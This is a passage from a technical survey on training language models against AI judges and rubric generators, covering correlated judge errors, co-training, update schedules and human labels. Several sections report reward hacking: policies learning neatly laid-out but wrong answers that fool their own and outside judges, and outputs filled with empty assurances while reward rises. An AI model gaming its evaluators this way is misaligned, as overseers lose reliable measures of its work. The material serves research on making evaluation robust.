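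Two judges that read the same answer don't meet the independence condition, because both can see features such as its length. If one wrongly passes long answers, the other only learns the same error more precisely with more unlabelled data.

Blum and Mitchell doubted that even web pages fully meet the condition, because the result seemed too good to be true. Unlabelled pages alone would narrow the possibilities to the right classifier, its exact reverse, and two that give every page the same label. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) covers cases where neither source is enough by itself. Co-training can still help there, but only if the two sources carry different enough information.

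### Errors that judges share before training

Language models from different companies make many of the same errors before anyone trains them together. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

However many judges a developer adds, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for several panels:

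| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The sample deliberately included items on which people disagree, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may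 be defensible readings.

Choosing judges from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are individually accurate. Among the strongest judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of judge, and found that the two types made errors in the same places and agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

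Strong and weak judges make less similar errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote was then right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but GPT, Claude and Grok had reached 93.3% without the others. Independent errors are useful only if the judges are also reasonably accurate.

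A low correlation between judges' votes doesn't prove that a panel is reliable either. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias (a preference for whichever answer appears in a certain place) had backed the losing answer. With 20% of labels reversed, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, as if the judges had become more independent, but verdicts backed by at least three-quarters of them were only 79% accurate.

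In one test of whether reinforcement learning makes judges' errors more alike, the error correlation among six judges fell slightly after 100 steps of GRPO, from 0.174 to 0.153. But each underlying model was trained separately, so the result doesn't show what happens when judges learn from one another.

### Agreement that comes from the rubric

Judges can also agree because they score under the same headings. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude, Gemini and GPT models score writing tasks. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. When the judges were given the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own criteria under them, the correlation rose to about 0.62. By this measure, shared headings account for about 62% of the agreement.

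One of the tasks was a pitch to investors for a Chinese tutoring company. Gemini scored it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude scored it 9.3, both praising its professional presentation. Neither mentioned the main problem, which was that China had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. Their agreement ended when the researchers asked the judges to recall relevant knowledge before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

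Judges with different rubrics may disagree because they are measuring different qualities, and a common rubric could make their scores easier to compare without making them less accurate. The 62% figure therefore doesn't mean that most agreement is meaningless. Song and colleagues had no human scores to test this explanation, and tested the headings on the output of only two models. But when every judge uses the same rubric generator, some agreement is likely even if the rubric misses what matters.

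Judges can also agree closely on averages while disagreeing on individual answers. The three judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers, which are what reinforcement learning uses, had a correlation of only 0.72.

### Critics that train on a shared target

Training can also remove independence that the components had at the start. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies critics that estimate future reward from a fixed set of recorded experience. The policy can't try actions in the real environment, so a common precaution is to train several critics and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The policy then learns from the average of their estimates minus the standard deviation.

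As in actor-critic learning, each critic learns to predict a target that includes an estimate of later reward. This estimate can be the critic's own (independent targets) or a single cautious estimate computed from the whole group and used by every critic (shared targets).

Sharing the target can turn the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. Errors in one estimate carry over to others, sometimes with a negative weight. Suppose an estimate depends on two earlier ones with weights of 1 and −0.5, and the critics' errors on those have standard deviations of 1 and 3. With independent targets, the weights apply to each critic's own errors, and the penalty is the standard deviation of the combined error. This can't be negative, and here it is about 1.8 if the two errors are unrelated. With shared targets, the weights apply to the standard deviations instead. The penalty is then $1 - 0.5 \times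 3 = -0.5$, so uncertainty raises the estimate.

In 221 of 1,000 simulated problems, shared targets produced a bonus of this kind for at least one action. On a harder benchmark, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, critics with shared targets failed completely. Critics with independent targets beat most earlier results, although the code for the two methods differed by only two lines. Critics that shared most of one network were also unreliable on the maze task. On easier tasks, one version of shared targets matched independent targets when there were four critics, but its performance often got worse with 64.

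Training every judge on the panel's consensus verdict would be a similar design, but the mathematics doesn't apply directly because judges don't usually build one estimate on another in this way. As in the model of two judges, the disagreement that remains after such training may be a poor indicator of their errors.

### Self-play that makes errors more convincing

A policy can also exploit a weakness that its judges already share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small language model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected answers to the same problem less likely. The policy had to answer in a fixed format without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

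Zhou also compared each final answer with the dataset's answer by exact match. This check was not an input to the judge or to training. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. The final judge–truth gap, averaged over three runs, was about 0.74.

In the notation used for the average reward, where $q$ is the policy's accuracy, $s$ the judge's acceptance rate for right answers and $f$ its false-positive rate, the gap is

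$$\text{gap} = (1-q)f - q(1-s)$$

Before training, $q$ was 0.209, $s$ was 0.964 and $f$ was 0.651, which gives a gap of 0.51. The gap can't exceed $1-q$, here about 0.80, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. This bound is therefore true by definition, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The informative finding is how close training brought the gap to this bound. When the policy could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was only 0.09.

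$f$ can rise without the judge becoming more lenient, because the wrong answers can change. Zhou tested this by scoring the answers with a frozen copy of the original judge. On a sample of 128 problems, the frozen judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The newly convincing answers were shorter and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. When training rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap barely changed and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

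The same answers also fooled judges that had played no part in training. The table gives results from one run, with $H = s - f$ as in the definition of collusion:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | $H$, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
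| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

The three-family ensemble still accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. It was barely stricter than Llama alone. The weights of the Llama and Gemma judges never changed, so their weaknesses were there before training. Training moved the policy's answers to where the judges' weaknesses overlap.

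Zhou then used the ensemble's verdict as the training reward. Accuracy didn't improve, but the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The training apparently also made wrong answers more convincing to a judge that was not part of the reward, Qwen3-14B, which accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

This does not always happen. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two. The clearest results also come from a policy whose reasoning Zhou had restricted. But when a small model wrote programs with full reasoning, it was right 30% of the time, and its own judge overstated that accuracy by 28 points even before training.

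### Why a vote can't remove a shared weakness

Suppose every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, measured by a number $z$. Judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with probability $g_i(z)$, which never falls as $z$ rises. A voting rule is monotone if changing one vote from no to yes never turns acceptance into rejection. Majority voting, unanimity and weighted voting with positive weights are monotone.

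Suppose each judge is assigned a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the answer if that number is no larger than $g_i(z)$. As $z$ rises and the answer becomes more plausible, votes can change only from no to yes, so the decision under a monotone rule can change only from rejection to acceptance. If every judge is almost certain to accept a wrong answer, the panel is almost certain to accept it too.

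Suppose half of the wrong answers look weak, and each of three judges accepts them with probability 0.4. The other half look convincing, and each judge accepts them with probability 0.9. Within each half, the judges err independently. Each judge therefore accepts 65% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent across all wrong answers, all three would accept only 27% of them, but the actual figure is 40%. If the policy learns to write only convincing wrong answers, all three judges accept 73% of them, and a majority accepts 97%.

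The argument applies only when judges rely on plausibility alone. A judge that runs a program or looks up a source has other information and can reject an answer however plausible it looks. Blum and Mitchell similarly require two learners to have different views of the data. The argument also doesn't show that a policy can always find convincing wrong answers, which depends on the task and the training method.

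### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, but this did little, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou instead required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well.

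If the judge solves each problem independently of the policy's answer, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. Under the earlier instruction the false-positive rate was 71.9%, so seeing the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's verdicts.

Zhou also trained the policy on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented the gap from growing, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

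The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each programming problem, then measured the gap for the program a judge preferred. Requiring an 8-billion-parameter judge to write its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

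The mathematics experiment was especially favourable in this respect because the same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, since only the policy had to answer without extended reasoning. In ordinary training, the policy can use extended reasoning too. If the policy and the judge are copies of one model, they may then make the same mistake on a problem, and the judge would accept the wrong answer. The limit of $1 - {}$accuracy would still hold, but the judge's accuracy could be low on the problems the policy gets wrong.

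Answers also have to be easy to match, as when correct solutions to an equation end in the same number. Two good essays may have almost nothing in common. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric before reading the essay instead, but did not test this. Such a rubric could still reward the wrong qualities.

### Can a trained verifier correct a majority vote?

Instead of using a judge, some methods have the policy answer each problem many times and treat the most common answer as correct. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that about 95% of the resulting rewards initially matched what the correct answer would have given. This fell to about 80% during training, even though the share of problems where the most common answer was correct stayed at around 70%.

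When a vote among a model's answers sets the label, the rewards can be more accurate than the label because wrong answers often differ from each other. Suppose the model answers a problem ten times. Three answers share one mistake, two are right, and the other five are wrong in different ways. The vote picks the shared mistake, but those five answers correctly get no reward, so half of the rewards are right. If training later makes nine of the ten answers repeat the mistake, the label is no worse than before, but at most one reward is right because the wrong answers no longer vary.

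CoVerRL trains one model to both solve problems and verify answers, without human labels. The model writes 32 answers to each problem, then checks the reasoning in up to eight of those that gave the most common result. The problem stays in training only if more than half of those checks pass. The verifier is rewarded for calling the most common answer right and the least common one wrong, with equal numbers of examples of each.

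With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of rewards stayed accurate. Average first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.9%, compared with 33.1% for majority voting alone. Without verifier updates, the score on one of these benchmarks, MATH500, fell from 69.0% to 64.6%, about the level of majority voting. Co-training therefore improved the policy as well as the labels.

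A verifier trained on majority votes can find errors in those votes, for a reason similar to Blum and Mitchell's. The vote counts only final answers, while the verifier reads the reasoning. If the wrong labels are scattered across many kinds of reasoning, the verifier can learn from the correct majority of labels and recognise some of the exceptions. It can't do this for a mistake that the model makes consistently with the same reasoning, because training then teaches the verifier to approve that reasoning.

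The verifier's measured performance fits this account. The share of wrong answers it caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded about 5% of correct ones. If 75% of majority answers are right, a filter with those final rates would leave labels that are about 85% correct. Much of the rise to 88% could therefore come from discarding problems rather than answering them better.

Balancing the two kinds of training example may also be important. A related method trained on majority votes without this balancing, and its verifier learned to reject everything. Accuracy after self-correction fell from about 45% to almost zero. That method also used a different optimiser, so it's unclear whether the lack of balancing caused the failure.

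CoVerRL shows that two roles can train on each other's output without both getting worse. Shared errors remain a concern, because about half of the wrong answers still pass the verifier, and each one that passes earns reward in both roles. Training lasted only two passes through the problems, too short to tell whether those errors would eventually become entrenched.

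## Which component to update first, how often, and whether to freeze it

A training schedule sets which components learn at each step. The simplest schedule updates all of them at once. Developers who train a rubric generator with a judge often freeze one while the other learns, then swap them, and they usually say this makes training more stable. There is less evidence for that claim than its popularity suggests.

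### Taking turns on a shared objective

The most detailed account of taking turns describes Rubric-ARM, the system of Xu and colleagues that wrote the thumb-war rubric. Its rubric generator $\pi_r$, with weights $\theta_r$, writes a rubric $r$, and its judge $\pi_j$, with weights $\theta_j$, makes a choice $o$ between two answers. If $o^*$ is the answer people preferred, both components maximise

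$$J(\theta_r,\theta_j)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_r,\;o\sim\pi_j}\big[\mathbb{1}(o=o^*)\big]$$

which is the probability that the judge, using a generated rubric, picks the preferred answer. Both are 8-billion-parameter models that first learn by imitating examples. They then go through three rounds of reinforcement learning, each on a fresh part of the data:

1. The generator stays frozen and writes one rubric for each pair of answers. The system stores these rubrics, and the judge trains on them with GRPO.
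2. The judge stays frozen. The generator writes six rubrics for each prompt, the judge gives one verdict with each, and a rubric earns 1 if the verdict is right.

The judge also earns a format reward if it addresses every criterion before giving a verdict. Both components have the same learning rate, so they are separated by training phases rather than by different learning rates, as in the two-timescale theorem.

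Xu and colleagues argue that updating both components at once would give each a moving target and make training unstable, but that isn't obvious for this objective. Apart from the format reward, both components are trained to increase the same function, $J$, so they play a potential game and have no opposing objectives to make them cycle. A small enough simultaneous step would raise $J$ too. Alternating updates do save computation, because the judge can reuse the stored rubrics, and Xu and colleagues argue that they also reduce noise.

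### What the variance theorem shows

Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric $r$. Let $u_j$ be the direction in which the judge's weights must move to make the right verdict more likely, and $u_r$ the direction that makes the sampled rubric more likely. When the judge trains on a stored rubric $\bar r$, the variance of its gradient estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_j \mid \bar r) = p(\bar r)\,(1-p(\bar r))\,\|u_j\|^2$$

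When the generator trains against a frozen judge, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_r) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\|u_r\|^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

The first term comes from randomness in the judge's verdicts, and the second comes from differences between the sampled rubrics. If $p = 0.7$ for every rubric and both vectors have length 1, the judge's variance is 0.21 and the generator's is $0.21 + 0.49 = 0.70$.

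The theorem states that the generator's variance exceeds the judge's, averaged over stored rubrics, whenever

$$\frac{\|u_r\|}{\|u_j\|} > \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+Cp}}$$

where $C$ is the generator's second term divided by $\mathbb{E}[p^2\|u_r\|^2]$. With $p = 0.7$ and $C = 0.5$, the generator's vector has to be at least 68% as long as the judge's. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge should learn first, so that the generator then learns from a steadier signal.

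The theorem supports this conclusion only weakly. Its condition is the desired inequality rearranged for a single rubric, so the proof adds little to the assumption. The comparison also favours the judge, because it measures the judge's noise with the rubric held fixed and the generator's noise across all rubrics. Storing one rubric per pair turns the differences between rubrics into a fixed error rather than removing them, since the judge trains on whichever rubric the generator happened to write.

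The formulas also describe a simpler method than the one Xu and colleagues used. They attribute the second term to differences in rubric quality, but the term is still 0.49 in the example, where every rubric is equally good. GRPO removes that part of the noise by subtracting the group's average reward. The first term largely disappears too, because the frozen judge always picks its most likely next word and so gives the same verdict for the same rubric and answers.

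Even a perfect comparison would show only which gradient is noisier, not whether alternating training converges or whether one update order leads to better evaluators.

### Reversing the order

Xu and colleagues also tested the training order. When the generator learned first, average accuracy over ten evaluator benchmarks fell from 74.8 to 72.4. On the Precise IF part of RewardBench 2, which tests strict instruction-following, accuracy fell from 41.9 to 24.4.

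Most of the average drop comes from that test, which has only about 160 prompts. The difference over the other nine benchmarks is about 0.8 points, and the reversed order did better on four of them. Removing the format reward while keeping the judge first lowered scores by almost the same amount, to 72.6 on average and 25.6 on Precise IF. This suggests that the strict test is sensitive to several training details.

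Taking a majority vote over five verdicts narrowed the gap between the two orders, to 76.2 versus 74.9 on average and 46.2 versus 39.4 on Precise IF. Since voting helped the reversed version so much, many of its errors on Precise IF were probably inconsistent verdicts rather than a consistent misunderstanding of the task.

The experiment also changes which component learns last. With three rounds, the standard order ends by fitting the generator to the final judge, while the reversed order ends by fitting the judge to the final generator. The better result could come from which component learns first or from which learns last. A run with an extra judge phase at the end would help separate the two explanations.

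Xu and colleagues report no run with simultaneous updates. Their comparison with separately trained components doesn't substitute for such a run, because those components were trained without reinforcement learning. Their results therefore show that alternating training can work well, but not that it works better than updating both components together.

### How other systems divide the updates

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, use a much finer schedule for a system called SERA. One 4-billion-parameter model splits a task into subtasks, hands them to copies of itself, and writes a rubric for each subtask before the copy starts work. The same model later scores the work against that rubric. Each training step updates the shared weights for only one of three skills: solving, splitting or rubric writing.

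| System | What stays frozen, and for how long | Update ratio | Evidence for the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues | The generator, then the judge, for one phase each | One judge phase, then one generator phase, three times | The reversed order scored lower; no simultaneous run |
| *RUBRIC-ARROW* | The generator, then the judge, for one phase each | The same | None; the experiments don't vary the schedule |
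| SERA, Lyu and colleagues | No weights; each rubric's text stays fixed while a copy works | 16 solving steps to 2 splitting and 2 rubric-writing steps | Preliminary experiments; no run that combines the updates |
| Cooper, Hong and colleagues | Nothing | One policy update and one reward-model update per step | A frozen reward model failed; no other ratio |

*RUBRIC-ARROW* includes a convergence proof, but it covers one phase at a time. After $T$ updates with the other component frozen, the average squared gradient is at most of order

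$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{G} + B_{\text{stale}} + B_{\text{clip}}$$

where $G$ is the number of outputs in a group and the last two terms cover errors from outdated samples and from GRPO's cap on updates. Longer phases shrink only the first term. When the next phase changes the other component, the first may no longer be near a stationary point. The proof doesn't cover that repeated displacement.

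The same system reduces noise in the judge's reward by comparing each score for one answer with the average of $n$ scores for the other. If the preferred answer's true mean score is higher by $\Delta$ and each score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the comparison favours the preferred answer with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

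where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta = \sigma$, this probability is 76% for $n = 1$ and 82% for $n = 6$. If the judge instead scores the worse answer higher by the same margin, averaging makes the comparison wrong more often, 82% of the time instead of 76%. Less noise makes the judge's existing preference clearer, whether or not it is the right one.

In SERA, the update ratio affects where the model settles as well as the pace of training. When small steps all update the same parameters, their effects add up, and the average movement is close to that of a weighted sum, although Lyu and colleagues say that the numbers 16, 2 and 2 are not weights on a combined reward. Suppose solving pulls one parameter towards 0 and rubric writing pulls it towards 1 with equal strength. Sixteen solving steps for every two rubric-writing steps will hold it near $2/18$, or 0.11.

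Shared weights also mean that skipping the evaluator's updates does not freeze it. SERA's solving steps change the same network that writes and scores rubrics.

Hong and colleagues use a schedule close to the simultaneous updating that Xu and colleagues warned against. At each step, the policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. The policy then updates on those scores, and the reward model updates on correct answers from the same batch, each paired with a version that another model has made incorrect. Each component therefore responds to the other's state before the update. Training still stayed stable for roughly 200 steps, perhaps because a rule-based checker picked the correct answers.

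CORE, the video system, updates its reward head five to ten times per generator step, so there is no agreed ratio across systems. Comparing ratios alone can't show which is right, because the systems' tasks and rewards differ too much.

### The case for a frozen judge

A developer can also leave the judge frozen for the whole run. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this with a 26-billion-parameter judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge reads a mathematics solution and gives a probability $p$ that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. To remove position bias, they listed the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averaged the results. They then calibrated the judge, meaning that they adjusted its probabilities to match how often it was right:

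$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that converts log-odds back into a probability. They fitted $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then kept them fixed.

During 100 steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against this judge, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the known correct answers and 72.8% after training on random rewards.

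Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment is good evidence that a frozen judge can work, but the conditions were favourable. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy. Hong and colleagues used a frozen reward model about the same size as the policy, and accuracy collapsed around step 120. Agnihotri and Kapoor's run ended before that step. The batches and tasks differed, so the step numbers aren't directly comparable, but a longer run would be a stronger test. Agnihotri and Kapoor also did only one run per reward.

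Something other than calibration may have prevented exploitation. A second frozen judge used the same model but read its probabilities from the ordinary next-word output. It was less well calibrated, with average rewards 0.09 to 0.13 below true accuracy, but its rewards didn't exceed true accuracy either. The policy trained on it reached 75.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

On problems the policy usually failed, the calibrated judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were right. A change in the mix of right and wrong answers could explain this even if the policy wasn't exploiting the judge. About 36% of the calibration answers were right. If that share falls to 17% and the judge still separates right from wrong answers equally well, an answer that scored 0.50 should now score about 0.27. In the main run, the policy was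 probably right much more than 36% of the time, which would explain why the same judge was underconfident there.

Such a shift doesn't change the ranking of answers to the same problem, so it does limited harm under GRPO. It matters more if a developer uses the score to decide which answers to accept. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the two calibration numbers on about a hundred labelled hard answers, which would update the judge's scale but keep its weights frozen.

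### The case for updating the judge

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* that a frozen verifier held back a policy that was still improving. They trained one model to both solve problems and check answers, without ground-truth labels. The verifier's accuracy rose when training updated both roles but fell when the verifier was frozen. Because a frozen verifier doesn't change, the fall suggests that the policy's new answers were harder to judge.

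Their schedule depends on each problem and not on the step number. The model answers a problem many times, and the share of answers that agree with the most common one determines what happens next:

- If agreement is high, the system treats the most common answer as correct and uses it to train both roles.
- If agreement is low, the verifier checks several candidate answers repeatedly. The system keeps candidates that pass more than half of their checks and uses the most common of these as the label for training both roles. If none passes, it skips the problem.
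- If agreement is in between, only the solver trains, using the most common answer.

Li and colleagues chose these rules after finding that the verifier improved the labels by more than five percentage points at some low levels of agreement, but by almost nothing at medium and high levels. Confident answers give the verifier cleaner labels, but the solver's consistent mistakes remain a problem, as in CoVerRL. The complete method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks to 42.5%, compared with 32.7% for plain majority voting and 45.6% for training on correct answers. The method also rewards variety in solution length, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of verifier updates alone.

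CoVerRL's policy also did worse without verifier updates. J-Zero adapts a judge together with the policy, and the judge improved on an outside test as well, with its accuracy on RM-Bench rising from 92.61% to 93.95% and cutting its errors by about 18%. Janvijay Singh, Austin Xu and colleagues studied how judges age more directly in 2025 by training mathematics judges on answers from weaker or stronger models. Most judges had trouble with answers from newer, stronger models but found older answers easier to judge. Continued training on new answers balanced performance on old and new answers better than training on either kind alone.

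But an update can help without raising the reward model's test accuracy. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed around 89.7%, varying by less than half a point. The policy didn't exploit this model, but it did exploit the frozen one, which had started at nearly the same accuracy. This may be because a policy needs many steps to learn to exploit a fault, and the updates changed the faults before it could. However, every update also brought in new rule-checked answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the reward model from the effect of better data.

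The rule-based checker also weakens the case for co-training, because a policy trained directly on it reached 57.5%, only half a point below the jointly trained system's 58.0%. A developer who has such a checker may not gain enough from a second model to justify training it.

Lyu and colleagues compared a frozen outside judge with an updated internal one. When the much larger Kimi model wrote and applied the rubrics, the policy succeeded on 73.1% of crafting tasks. When the small policy wrote and applied them itself, and trained its rubric writing on verified outcomes, it succeeded on 74.8%. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, but the result shows that an updated small judge can match a frozen large one when it has reliable outcomes to learn from.

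These results are consistent if the need to update the judge depends mainly on how much stronger it is than the policy. A much stronger judge can stay frozen through a short run, but one about as strong as the policy will probably need updates. In that case, the quality of the judge's training labels matters more than the exact update ratio.

### Slowly moving copies and stopped gradients

A developer can train against a slowly moving copy of the judge as a middle option between freezing the judge and updating it at every step. The copy's weights follow the live judge's with a delay, usually as a running average. A related method, the stopped gradient, treats one network's output as a fixed target and doesn't adjust that network to make the target easier to match.

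Both are familiar from self-supervised learning, which trains image networks without labels. Two networks receive different crops of the same picture, and training rewards them for producing matching outputs. They can do this trivially by giving every picture the same output, just as two judges can agree by approving everything. BYOL, a 2020 method, avoided this with a slow copy, a stopped gradient and a small extra network called a predictor. Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He then showed with SimSiam that the slow copy wasn't essential.

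Yuandong Tian, Xinlei Chen and Surya Ganguli explained much of this in 2021 by analysing linear networks. A version with one number per network shows the mechanism. Let each picture be a number with variance 1, and let each crop add independent noise with variance 0.25. The network multiplies a crop $x_1$ by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$ to match the network's output for the other crop, $x_2$. The loss is

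$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(pwx_1 - wx_2)^2\big] = \tfrac12 w^2\,(1.25p^2 - 2p + 1.25)$$

The bracket is never below 0.45, so ordinary gradient descent always shrinks $w$ towards 0, the trivial solution. If training instead treats $wx_2$ as a fixed target, the updates become

$$w' = pw(1-1.25p) - 0.05w, \qquad p' = w^2(1-1.25p) - 0.05p$$

where the last term in each is weight decay. Starting from $w = p$, the two stay equal. They shrink to 0 if they start below about 0.054, and settle at about 0.75 if they start above it. Without the predictor, $p$ is fixed at 1 and $w$ always shrinks to 0, even with the stopped gradient. Tian and colleagues found the same in their larger model, where avoiding the trivial solution required both the predictor and the stopped gradient.

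At any resting point, the slowly moving copy equals the live network. The possible resting points in this example, including the useful solution, are therefore the same with or without the copy. The copy can still change which resting point training reaches, and how smoothly.

Later work clarified when these devices are enough. In 2022, Alexander Li, Alexei Efros and Deepak Pathak found that SimSiam can partly collapse when the network is too small for its dataset, so that its outputs vary in only some of the available directions. The same year, Yunhao Tang and colleagues studied a similar method in reinforcement learning and showed that stopping the gradient and making the predictor learn faster than the main network both help prevent collapse. In 2025, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced LeJEPA, which adds a loss term that directly requires the outputs to spread out in all directions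 and uses neither a slow copy nor a stopped gradient.

For judges, the most important limit is that a non-trivial solution can still be wrong. The network in the example learns whatever the two crops have in common. Two judges that read the same answer both see its length, so a stopped gradient could keep their scores from becoming constant and still let them score by length.

Pulling a judge towards a slowly updated copy of itself can delay drift considerably. Suppose the judge has a constant push towards leniency of 0.02, as in the model of two judges. It is drawn towards the copy with weight 1, and the copy follows it at a rate of 0.01. The pair then drifts at about 1% of the judge's original speed. With $\eta = 0.1$, the judge's error after 10,000 steps is about 0.2 instead of 20, but it still reaches 20 after about a million steps. A permanently frozen copy would stop the drift but preserve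 the copy's own errors.

### What a better schedule can fix

A schedule can reduce noise and cycling. Alternating updates stopped the two opposing judges from spiraling outward, and a faster judge made the example of the self-reinforcing habit converge instead of cycling.

If the components have separate weights and all keep learning from the same rewards, changing which one updates first or how often can't move a resting point, because every expected update there is zero. The two judges with a push of 0.02 and an anchor of 0.05 still rest at an error of 0.4 even if one updates ten times as often as the other. If there are several resting points, the schedule can affect which one training reaches, but not in a way that depends on which is closest to human judgment. Freezing a judge does change where the others settle, because they then adapt to its errors.

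The reward can make a large difference even when the schedule stays the same. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues added a reward for rubrics that spread out the scores of different attempts, whether or not the better attempts scored higher. Average success on the crafting tasks fell from 74.8% to 65.8%, below the 72.3% they got without training the rubric writer.

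## Human labels inside the training loop

If the rewards make training settle in the wrong place, labels from outside the loop can correct this, but changing the update schedule can't. When a judge accepts a proof that an expert has marked as wrong, the next update makes the judge stricter. A more lenient judge makes this mistake more often, so the correction is stronger.

In the model of two judges, the weight $\lambda$ stood for this pull, and a constant push $\beta$ towards leniency left a bias of $\beta/\lambda$. The weight is not simply the share of prompts with labels, because it also depends on how strongly each label corrects the judge. Suppose a share $p$ of prompts has labels, each label corrects an error of $m$ by $gm$, and each unlabelled prompt adds a push of $u$. The error settles where the two balance:

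$$p\,g\,m = (1-p)\,u, \qquad m = \frac{(1-p)\,u}{p\,g}$$

Cutting the labelled share from 10% to 1% multiplies the remaining error by 11, but weighting each label 11 times as heavily cancels that increase. So no single percentage of labels is enough for every pipeline.

### Labels on one prompt in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution and then, with its current weights, judged whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run trained on the correct answers.

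When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

On some prompts, the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answer before asking for its verdict. Providing these labels on 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable through the extended training. With labels on 1%, or about one prompt in each batch of 96, accuracy fell only slightly.

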